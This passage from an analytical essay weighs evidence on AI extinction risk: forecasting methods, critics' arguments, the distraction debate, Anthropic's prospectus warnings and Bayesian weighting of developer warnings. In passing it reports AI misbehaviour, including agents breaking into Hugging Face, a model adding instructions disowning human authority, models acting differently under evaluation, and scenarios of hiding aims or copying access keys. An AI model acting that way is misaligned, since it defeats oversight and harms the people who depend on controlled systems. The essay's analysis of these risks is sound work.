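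Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable model of how the event comes about. Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids this way, although nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they know how frequency falls as energy rises. Suppose, using invented figures, that impacts of a certain energy happen once a year, impacts ten times as powerful once a decade, and impacts a hundred times as powerful once a century. If the pattern continues, an impact a million times as powerful happens about once in a million years. Scientists can then use data from nuclear weapons tests, and some physics, to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.

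The method works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on how people govern them, and nobody has a tested model of either. Some forecasters have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far less reliable than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address loss of control.

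In a comment under the essay, a reader notes another difference between asteroid risk and AI risk. Scientists can calculate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, then estimate how much a deflection programme would help. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. An estimate of the probability of extinction by AI therefore includes a guess about precautions, which makes it hard to use in deciding whether more are needed.

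The remaining basis for a forecast is the forecaster's own judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other events, spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while at least a quarter of the superforecasters said 0.12% or less. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid participants for persuading others. Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% also rests on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor would give it no more authority than anyone else's.

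### What a forecaster's record can show

People usually decide which forecasters to trust from their past scores. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such scores would not reveal that someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answered different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which was better.

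This overstates the difficulty. The number is so large because very few of the questions concern rare events, and luck on the others hides the difference. An examiner could instead look only at the questions to which a forecaster gave 1%. If 1% was right and the events are independent, the chance that none of 300 such events happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If none of them happened, that would be good evidence that the forecaster had exaggerated the risk.

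But those 300 questions would be about things like coups and bank failures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, more basically, that skill at forecasting such events may not carry over to AI catastrophe. If someone who was good at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, their record on elections would not convince anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to err upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but they leave these out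 because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom have to defend their own numbers.

### Beliefs that reasonable people can reject

The essay's political argument rests on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the people burdened by its policy. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a restriction on publishing AI models openly. Companies and researchers who use such models would lose something valuable now because of a danger that might never arise, and officials could offer them only someone's guess at how likely that danger is.

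Supporters of a burden of proof on developers can apply the same principle to companies. A company that builds a system its own researchers think could kill everyone is exposing the public to that risk based on a belief that things will probably go well, and reasonable people can reject that belief too. The principle therefore doesn't settle the matter until people agree whether training a powerful model is a freedom that the state would limit or a risk that the company imposes on others. Narayanan and Kapoor assume it is a freedom, while Stuart Russell, in his comparison with nuclear plants, assumes it is a risk to others.

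Another commenter points out that uncertainty about the risk weakens arguments against restricting AI as well as arguments for it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. They can believe this without putting a number on the risk, but it is still a confident claim about something they consider almost impossible to assess.

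Their argument is strongest against measures that make sense only if the probability of extinction is high, such as stopping AI development. It is much weaker against precautions that take little effort, such as stopping a grid agent from copying its access keys, because a regulator can justify these without estimating that probability.

### Intelligence and physical power

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, attacks the scenarios themselves in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. A summary of an earlier version, the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), lists three fallacies that Mueller finds in stories of doom: that a machine can have general intelligence like a human's, that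 machines will have human goals and a wish to survive, and that a machine that calculates better than people will thereby gain unlimited power over the physical world.

The third point is the most useful for judging a scenario. A system that could design a perfect virus would still need a laboratory, supplies, and people or machines to do the work. A scenario that goes straight from a very intelligent system to one that controls everything leaves out the steps that a government could block.

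*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests how an AI system might fill the gap. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate people with persuasive messages, and break into infrastructure through software flaws that nobody else has found. But the paper supports this partly by defining superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning. A system that fits the definition would be very hard to stop, but part of what Mueller disputes is whether anyone can build one, and the definition doesn't show that anyone can.

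Scenario writers can give a better answer: people may hand AI the power themselves. In the invented grid failure, the company gave the agent an instruction to follow and administrator access, so it needed neither physical strength nor a fear of death. Mueller's objections are even easier to answer in cases of misuse, since a terrorist would supply the goal and do the physical work. Mueller is right that a scenario should account for the physical means at each step, and many of the shorter ones don't.

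### Checkpoints on the path to extinction

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (*Noema* magazine, July 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ask what would have to happen before extinction by AI became a realistic threat. Three of the four authors are academics in Montreal, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible.

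When one species has wiped out another, they write, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the environment. They then look for places along each path where people could step in:

- **Resources.** AI depends on people for its chips, power and raw materials. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and preserve humanity, much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, chip-making and construction were all fully automated, and every major step towards that would be a checkpoint.
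- **Killing.** AI could kill on a huge scale if it had autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. Governments would have to build such systems first, and people should try to stop them whether or not the AI is intelligent.
- **Environment.** AI could harm the climate through its energy use, but data centres do not build themselves.

Because these signs would appear in advance, Richards and colleagues think governments need not make extinction a global priority now. They expect flawed and not very intelligent systems are more likely to cause mass deaths than a superintelligence is.

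Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would recognise when to stop, or agree to do so. New abilities have appeared in models without warning, and developers still understand little about how their models work. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and no leading developer joined in. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the institute, but the lack of response is publicly documented.

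The checkpoints may also come too late. In *AI 2027*, the vote on whether to stop Agent-4 takes place before anyone has automated the economy, so an inspector who watched only mines, factories and weapons would have had nothing to report. Richards and colleagues might reply that Agent-4 could still be stopped at that point, because it would still need people. The disagreement would then be about whether a system could hide its aims until it no longer needed people, and only an account of the intermediate steps can help settle that.

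Their proposal already contains such an account, since a list of checkpoints is a simple threat model. They reject extinction as a priority, but they reach that conclusion using the scenario writers' method.

### Who benefits from talk of extinction

Other critics focus less on whether the scenarios are plausible than on who benefits from them. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a preprint from the University of Tunis, El Louadi (2025) argues that talk of extinction serves companies that already hold most of the computing power and data. If the main danger is a future superintelligence, the few firms able to build one look like the only credible experts on safety. El Louadi claims that this shields them from competition and privacy law, while the public comes to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

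The belief that AGI is close also attracts money. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes claims about AGI's transformative effects as central to AI companies' pitch to investors. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* advises policymakers to be doubly suspicious when industry backs a proposal that treats AGI as necessarily in the public interest.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that powerful companies dominate policy debates in many industries, and that tobacco and energy firms did so by playing down dangers. Academics and civil society figures with no stake in the companies also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A claim that is useful to a company can still be true. El Louadi's argument, unlike the related charge that warnings are marketing, would apply even if the companies were sincere.

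El Louadi also treats concern about concentrated power as an alternative to concern about superintelligence, but concentrated power is a serious problem even in the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. A legislator who took that scenario seriously would have another reason to enforce competition law.

He also argues that, by November 2025, nobody had observed sustained self-improvement by AI, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that resisted correction, although he adds that this does not rule out acceleration later. These claims cover the record only up to that date, and events of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, bear on them.

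Some of his evidence was weak even then. He notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. But the maximum score is 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach it. His table of "observable" harms also includes a forecast that more than 300 million jobs are "at risk".

In a more systematic review, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases in September 2024, found 233 entries on existential risk and AI, and analysed 81 peer-reviewed papers. Many of the papers made bold claims with little support, and some tied loss of control to machines becoming conscious. Few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of AI companies. The three researchers want less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how society uses and depends on AI now. Their warning about the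 journal literature is fair, but they say that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. *AI 2027*, for instance, was published after their search and outside the journals.

### What the distraction argument claims

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Richards and colleagues argue that making extinction a priority leaves less for other problems, because governments pass only so many laws each year, funders have limited money, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. They add that work on present harms would also help to prevent extinction, while work on extinction may do little for present harms.

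The argument depends on a causal claim, that people would do more about harms such as biased decisions, surveillance, disinformation and job losses if they heard less about extinction. Supporting this claim requires evidence that the attention would otherwise have gone to these present harms, rather than to unrelated subjects such as tax policy or sport. Evidence that the two subjects compete for newspaper space isn't enough. The effect may also differ between public concern, a committee's time and a research budget.

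Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. They recruited participants through the platform Prolific and balanced them for gender and ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

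Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

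The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the large number of tests. Researchers usually look for a figure below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
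| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

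The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In the third study, where participants rated everything, they considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

The second study gives some support to the distraction claim. Its existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points, and the adjusted result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce the drop. Based on its published figures, the effect there was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4 points, so a small distraction effect is possible, but one as large as in the second study is unlikely.

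### Attention in committees and budgets

Reading five headlines differs from following years of coverage. More importantly, a participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, while a committee with one free afternoon has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Hoes was careful in her summary for the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post, goes too far when it cites the study as proof that the distraction claim is untrue.

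There is less evidence about lawmakers. For *Regulating AI* (2026), Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues read the reports of all 18 American state AI committees that had published one. None of the reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals, while 48% of the research documents they used for comparison did. Discrimination appeared in 61% of the reports and misinformation in 44%. Governor Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes the same month he vetoed SB 1047, as Swoboda and colleagues note. News coverage also tends to focus on tangible social harms, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025).

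So in the American states, at least, talk of extinction had not crowded out other concerns. But most of the committees reported between 2023 and early 2025, before the recent run of warnings, and nobody knows what they would have written if extinction had never come up. There is also evidence of influence in Europe. Bareis and colleagues point out that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the 2023 extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament that September.

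The two concerns need not compete. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social harms of present systems can make other existential risks worse. If so, reducing those harms helps with both. But not every measure will help with both. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing biased material from training data, for example, might do nothing against loss of control, so a research funder could still have to choose between the two.

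### Measures that do not depend on the forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and worth having even if the risk is negligible. They also want policymakers to respond faster to new evidence, and they think forecasts of AI's economic effects, which others can check, could help.

Richards and colleagues want transparency rules and rules against inappropriate uses of AI, along with public education and software to counter manipulation. They would keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, and they support some research on extinction. They are wary of limits on publishing models because such limits might make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. El Louadi would focus on job losses, bias and the ownership of computing power.

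Resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, does well on Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Backup generators in hospitals are useful whether a storm, a criminal or an AI agent cuts off the power. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which treats loss of control as a serious risk, also recommends resilience, because it doesn't require slowing AI development or solving alignment. The paper adds that resilience could make it easier for officials to shut down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system, a step they might otherwise hesitate to take because the shutdown itself would hurt people. In the invented grid failure, better-prepared hospitals would make a nine-day blackout less deadly, so the governor could order it sooner.

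Resilience helps only if somebody survives, so it is a weak answer to anyone who thinks extinction is likely. Generators, vaccine factories and offline copies of bank records also protect against different events, and a government that can't afford all of them has to decide which events to prepare for. Past events are a reasonable guide to storms and most crime, but for harms that have not happened yet, the government would need at least a threat model, even if it ignored every estimate of the chance of extinction.

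## How much weight a developer's own warning can bear

Critics who dismiss the developers' warnings usually think either that the companies don't believe what they are saying or that nobody could know whether it is true. Each doubt needs its own evidence, because an Anthropic researcher could be sincerely afraid and still be wrong about AI, and a company could be right even if it has something to sell.

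### What a company could gain

According to the marketing explanation, talk of extinction attracts customers and investors by making AI sound powerful. Marx, a Canadian technology critic, makes this case in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, a reply to Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Marx compares Coxon's fears to the plot of a science fiction film and doubts that the industry is the most trustworthy source on its own future.

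The regulatory-capture explanation is that companies want rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. If a licence cost $100 million, Anthropic could easily pay, but a new competitor might have to give up. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that some people see Amodei as a "doomer" who wants to slow AI down, shape it to his liking and shut out the competition.

The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's Substack, reported in December 2024 that of the people then running the largest technology companies, only Musk had said explicitly that AI poses an existential risk. This counts against the marketing explanation, which implies that most companies that profit from AI would talk about extinction. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models, compared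 AI to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg evidently expected talk of extinction to be bad for business. In 2014 he reportedly asked Musk to tone down his warnings because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

The capture explanation fits the record of 2024 no better. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047. Amodei argued in 2025 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, but he might have done so because he feared AI or because he hoped to burden his rivals.

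These tests aren't conclusive. Microsoft and Apple have many other products to sell, whereas OpenAI early on had to persuade backers that AI was momentous. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In November 2023 he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and in a September 2024 essay the only downside he specified was disruption to jobs. In the Obsolete Newsletter's view, he believed the early warnings and softened them under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. A reader replied that his record fits someone who used fear to raise money and stopped once safety got in the way of profit.

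Companies can benefit from sincere warnings, so showing that a company gains from a warning doesn't show that it made the warning up. Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI down gave the companies "essentially free publicity" by insisting that it would soon change the world, though he thinks most of them meant well. Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how careful it is, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). That sales pitch depends on the danger, because a careful supplier is worth paying for only if carelessness is dangerous.

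### What the warnings have cost

A warning is more convincing if the speaker stands to lose something by giving it. Althouse (2026), in the blog post *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, quotes a Washington Post report that people on the political right accused Coxon, "with little evidence", of being a plant who wanted to scare lawmakers into restricting the industry. Althouse objects that "little evidence" doesn't mean no evidence, but offers none.

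Anthropic told investors that its public positions on safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, lost government contracts and visa decisions that affect its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which draws on Politico's reporting. President Trump called the concerns "a hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports. But the Pentagon imposed the heaviest penalty in Newsbeast's account, labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, because the company refused to let it use Anthropic's tools in certain offensive operations, not because of any warning about extinction.

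Investors don't seem to have punished the company. Some hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, Tom's Hardware reports, well above SpaceX's $1.78 trillion.

### Pauses and racing

A developer's decision to give up sales is better evidence that it believes its own warnings than an essay is. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos model and gave it only to selected corporations so that they could prepare defences against hacking, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI later announced it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. These decisions are good evidence that the companies take some dangers seriously. But the danger with Mythos was mainly hacking, and a company could fear that without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

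Meanwhile, both companies keep building more capable systems. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company's business plan centers on "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. By thezvi's count, Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. David Hsu, a professor at Wharton business school, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that AI's capabilities could outpace safety.

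Developers who warn about AI while racing to build it may be sincere, although they look hypocritical. Suppose an executive believes that the risk of extinction is 10% if the company stays in the race and 12% if it leaves the field to less careful rivals. Staying in is then the safer choice, even though a 10% risk is appalling. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* quotes Ian Prasad Philbrick of Slate, who writes that some developers have "talked themselves into continuing to work" by this reasoning. He calls it a "one-way ratchet toward greater AI risk", since every company can say the same about the others. An executive who thought the risk was negligible would also stay in the race, so outsiders can't tell from the racing alone which belief an executive holds.

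### Why extinction appears in a prospectus

The threat of lawsuits makes the existential-risk sentence in Anthropic's S-1 weaker evidence of what the company believes, even though the same threat makes the filing look like unusually strong testimony.

Under the SEC rule reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*, a risk factor is a "material" factor that makes an investment "speculative or risky". The company must explain how each risk affects its business or its shares, which is why the filing focuses on harm to Anthropic itself. According to *Risk Factors*, the law firm Cooley's guide to drafting an S-1, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of information. The test has no minimum probability, so an unlikely event can qualify if it would be ruinous.

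Under U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, people who buy a company's shares can sue its directors and everyone who signed the registration statement if it omits a material fact that it should contain. This gives companies a reason to include even unlikely disasters, since an omission could be very expensive and a disclosure adds only a paragraph. Cooley tells companies to expect at least 30 pages of risks and lists "liability mitigation" among the purposes of disclosing them. According to National Law Review, the SEC amended its rule in 2020 partly to encourage shorter, more specific lists. *Risk Factor Disclosures Should Not Create More Risk For Companies*, by Eichenberger and Zelichov, reports that the lists have grown since then.

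American law also protects forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* excludes initial public offerings such as Anthropic's. Companies going public can still rely on an older doctrine, "bespeaks caution", under which courts may excuse a wrong forecast if suitable warnings surrounded it. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) therefore advises companies to put cautionary language in any offering document. The SEC also doesn't allow companies to offset a risk factor with reassuring language, according to Securities Law Blog's *Risk Factor Disclosures For Reporting Public Companies* (2014). This convention partly explains why a reader may find 93 pages of warnings without reassurance.

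Anthropic's lawyers had a further reason to mention extinction. The company's chief executive and staff had already warned of it in public. If the prospectus had left it out, an investor who later lost money could have asked why. Semafor's business editors anticipated this problem in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), which came out more than six weeks before the filing. They drafted a spoof risk factor offering no guarantee that the company's products "will not precipitate the collapse of civilization".

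The sentence is also more guarded than the headlines suggest. KSAT describes the passage as discussing "concerns" that AI poses such risks, and Newsbeast says Anthropic attributes the warning to researchers and policymakers. On this reading, Anthropic told investors something nobody disputes, that many informed people, including some of its own, are worried, but did not say how worried the company itself is.

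Legal caution doesn't fully explain the warning in Anthropic's filing, since other companies face the same rules. *AI And Securities Class Action Litigation* (Milev and Flores, 2025) reports that about 76% of S&P 500 companies mentioned AI in their annual reports in 2025, up from 28% in 2021. But *Major Tech Companies Are Quietly Warning of A.I. Risks in SEC Filings* (Observer, 2024) found that the risks described in such documents were ones such as misinformation at Meta and copyright claims at Microsoft. Anthropic probably went further because its leaders had already said more in public. If so, the filing adds little to their earlier statements.

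Thezvi thinks the filing plays the danger down "quite a lot". He complains that Anthropic mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem, tries to sound like a normal company and understates how much it would sacrifice for safety. This is plausible, because a company selling shares doesn't want to frighten buyers. But its lawyers want the document to list more risks, so the text is poor evidence that the company believes the danger is either large or small.

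The filing is better evidence about what has already happened. According to Reuters' *Do hypothetical risk disclosures give rise to securities claims?* (2023), most courts will find a warning that something "may" occur misleading if it has already occurred or is nearly certain to. Some judges compare such a warning to telling a hiker that there might be a ditch ahead when the Grand Canyon is a foot away. Securities lawyers Eichenberger and Zelichov think the comparison is unfair to companies, but the courts' approach gives companies a strong reason to disclose real incidents. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic describes one from September 2025, when it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 targets. A legislator can put more weight on that account than on the filing's sentence about humanity.

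### What insiders know

The Washington Post argued in an editorial that people who work closely with AI have no "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become" and cannot say how society will adapt. The Week, which quotes the editorial, points out that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, co-founded an AI company in 2025, so the sceptics' motives need checking as well.

The editorial is right about machines that don't exist, but insiders know about existing models that the public hasn't seen. They can watch a model in training months before its release and compare it with its predecessors. Tom's Hardware mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that added its own instructions, stating that it did not answer to corporations or governments. Outsiders learn of such behaviour only if the company tells them. An insider's warning about what next year's models may be able to do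 therefore deserves more attention than the same warning from a newspaper columnist.

Companies can miss what their own systems are doing. According to Singal, OpenAI did not know its agents had broken into Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. Anthropic warns investors that models may recognise evaluations and behave differently, and that some new capabilities may go unnoticed until after release.

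A claim about extinction also requires knowledge of how pathogens spread, how armies control their weapons and how governments react in an emergency. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Marcus complains that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields in which they expect it to happen. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND research institute, calls their estimates "prophecies" that depend on untestable assumptions. He and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as possible means of extinction. They could not rule out extinction, but found that each means would require human action and that anyone attempting it would face significant constraints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their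 own* (2026).

Vermeer knows more about these constraints than most AI researchers do. But he hasn't seen a superintelligence either, so he can't be sure the same constraints would stop one. A useful estimate would have to combine his kind of knowledge with an insider's.

Marcus believes that Coxon exaggerates how soon the danger will come, but finds his account of the thinking inside two leading companies plausible. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* notes that Coxon was a 27-year-old junior researcher, and objects to the assumption that the people who build a technology must understand it best. The same article reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% "not unreasonable". Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, which makes his sincerity easier to trust, but he presumably no longer sees Google's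 unreleased models.

Eminent people have also been wrong about the end of the world. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell's warning that humanity "may well become extinct before the end of the century", meaning the twentieth. The example should make people wary of trusting a warning because of who gave it, although past warnings of extinction can only have been wrong, since nobody would be left to record a correct one.

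### Disagreement among people who should know

The people with the best access disagree. Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for slower development in September 2026, while Huang described the fears as a "distraction". He added that if the companies can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Huang sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, so his reassurance needs the same scrutiny as Anthropic's warnings.

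According to Talking Points Memo, current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic variously put the chance of extinction at under 10%, over 10% or over 50%. They have worked with much the same models. If access to those models settled the question, their estimates would be closer together, so most of the difference probably comes from their assumptions about the future.

Experts outside the companies are also divided. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the Stanford AI Index as evidence that there is no consensus on extinction. The editorial treats this as grounds for calm, but when experts disagree, a legislator can't cite "the experts" as agreeing either that the risk is small or that it is large.

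### How far a warning should change a belief

A reader can use Bayes' rule to combine these doubts. Under the rule, how much new evidence should change a belief depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false.

**Worked example, with invented figures.** A legislator calls the risk "serious" if AI has at least a 5% chance of causing human extinction within ten years, and starts out 10% confident that it is serious. A developer would give a warning with probability 0.8 if the risk is serious and 0.4 if it isn't, so a warning is twice as likely in the first case. After hearing one, the legislator's confidence should be

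(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.08 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 18%.

Further warnings are easier to add using odds. Confidence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Each independent warning doubles the odds, so three of them give 8 to 9, or 8 ÷ 17 ≈ 47%. This is the legislator's confidence that the risk is serious, not the probability of extinction.

The next table shows how much the answer depends on who is speaking. Each row starts from 10%.

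| What the legislator hears | Odds multiplied by | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One warning | 2 | 18% |
| Three independent warnings | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 47% |
| One warning and two that mostly repeat it | 2 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 2.4 | 21% |
| One warning from a company that would probably give it anyway | 0.8 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.07 | 11% |
| One warning and one independent denial | 2 × ⅓ ≈ 0.67 | 7% |

In the third row, the two later speakers rely on the same source as the first, so each of their warnings multiplies the odds by only 1.1. The fourth row represents the marketing explanation. If a company would warn with probability 0.75 even when the risk is not serious, because fear helps it sell its product, its warning is almost worthless as evidence. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have included the existential-risk sentence whether or not the risk was serious, so the filing belongs in this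 row too.

The last row applies if every developer who doesn't warn denies the risk. A denial then has probability 0.2 if the risk is serious and 0.6 if it isn't, so it divides the odds that the risk is serious by three. A legislator who counts the warnings and ignores the denials will therefore end up too worried. But Huang would probably have called the fears a distraction whether or not the risk was serious, so his denial should lower the odds by much less.

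The warnings of 2026 are far from independent. Amodei, Hubinger and Coxon have worked at Anthropic, and Amodei, Coxon and Christiano have worked at OpenAI. Hubinger was responding to Coxon, and Hinton to Hubinger. Many people in this circle have read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Five warnings from this circle may be worth one and a half independent ones, which would raise the probability in the example from 10% to about 24%.

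A legislator who wants stronger evidence than a developer's warning needs a source that doesn't depend on the same people and arguments. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could be that source if they run their own tests and can publish what they find. Such an evaluator might have an 80% chance of reporting a problem if the risk is serious and a 10% chance if it isn't. A single report would then raise a legislator's belief that the risk is serious from 10% to 47%, as much as three independent warnings that each double the odds.

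## Whether scenarios improve or distort judgement

An invented story, unlike an outside evaluator's report, is not evidence about a real system, since somebody could have written it whether the danger was large or small. A legislator who reads about the grid failure may still come away more worried. The legislator has good reason to raise an estimate of the risk if the story revealed an overlooked weakness, such as an agent's access to the backups, but not if it only made the failure easier to picture. Psychologists have tried to tell these two effects apart, mainly by looking for estimates that cannot all be right.

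### Details that make an event seem likelier

A deadly flood caused by an earthquake can't be more probable than a deadly flood from any cause. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman showed that people often judge the more specific event to be more probable, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known test, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, 85% of the students chose the second option.

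Some critics blame the wording, because students might take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. That misreading can't explain the tests closest to policy, in which each person saw only one version of an event. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood. That July they gave similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts.

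| Who estimated | Event | Event alone | With a cause or trigger added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% (Californian earthquake) |
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (Soviet invasion of Poland) |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% (dramatic rise in prices) |

*The figures are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers.*

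The students' error would hardly change a policy. The forecasters' error on diplomatic relations is more serious, because an estimate three times too high makes the expected loss three times too high. *Conjunction Fallacy* applies the finding to futurists and asks readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. It was posted on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI catastrophe write. Like the forecasters in Istanbul, legislators usually read a scenario without a plain statement of the event to compare it with.

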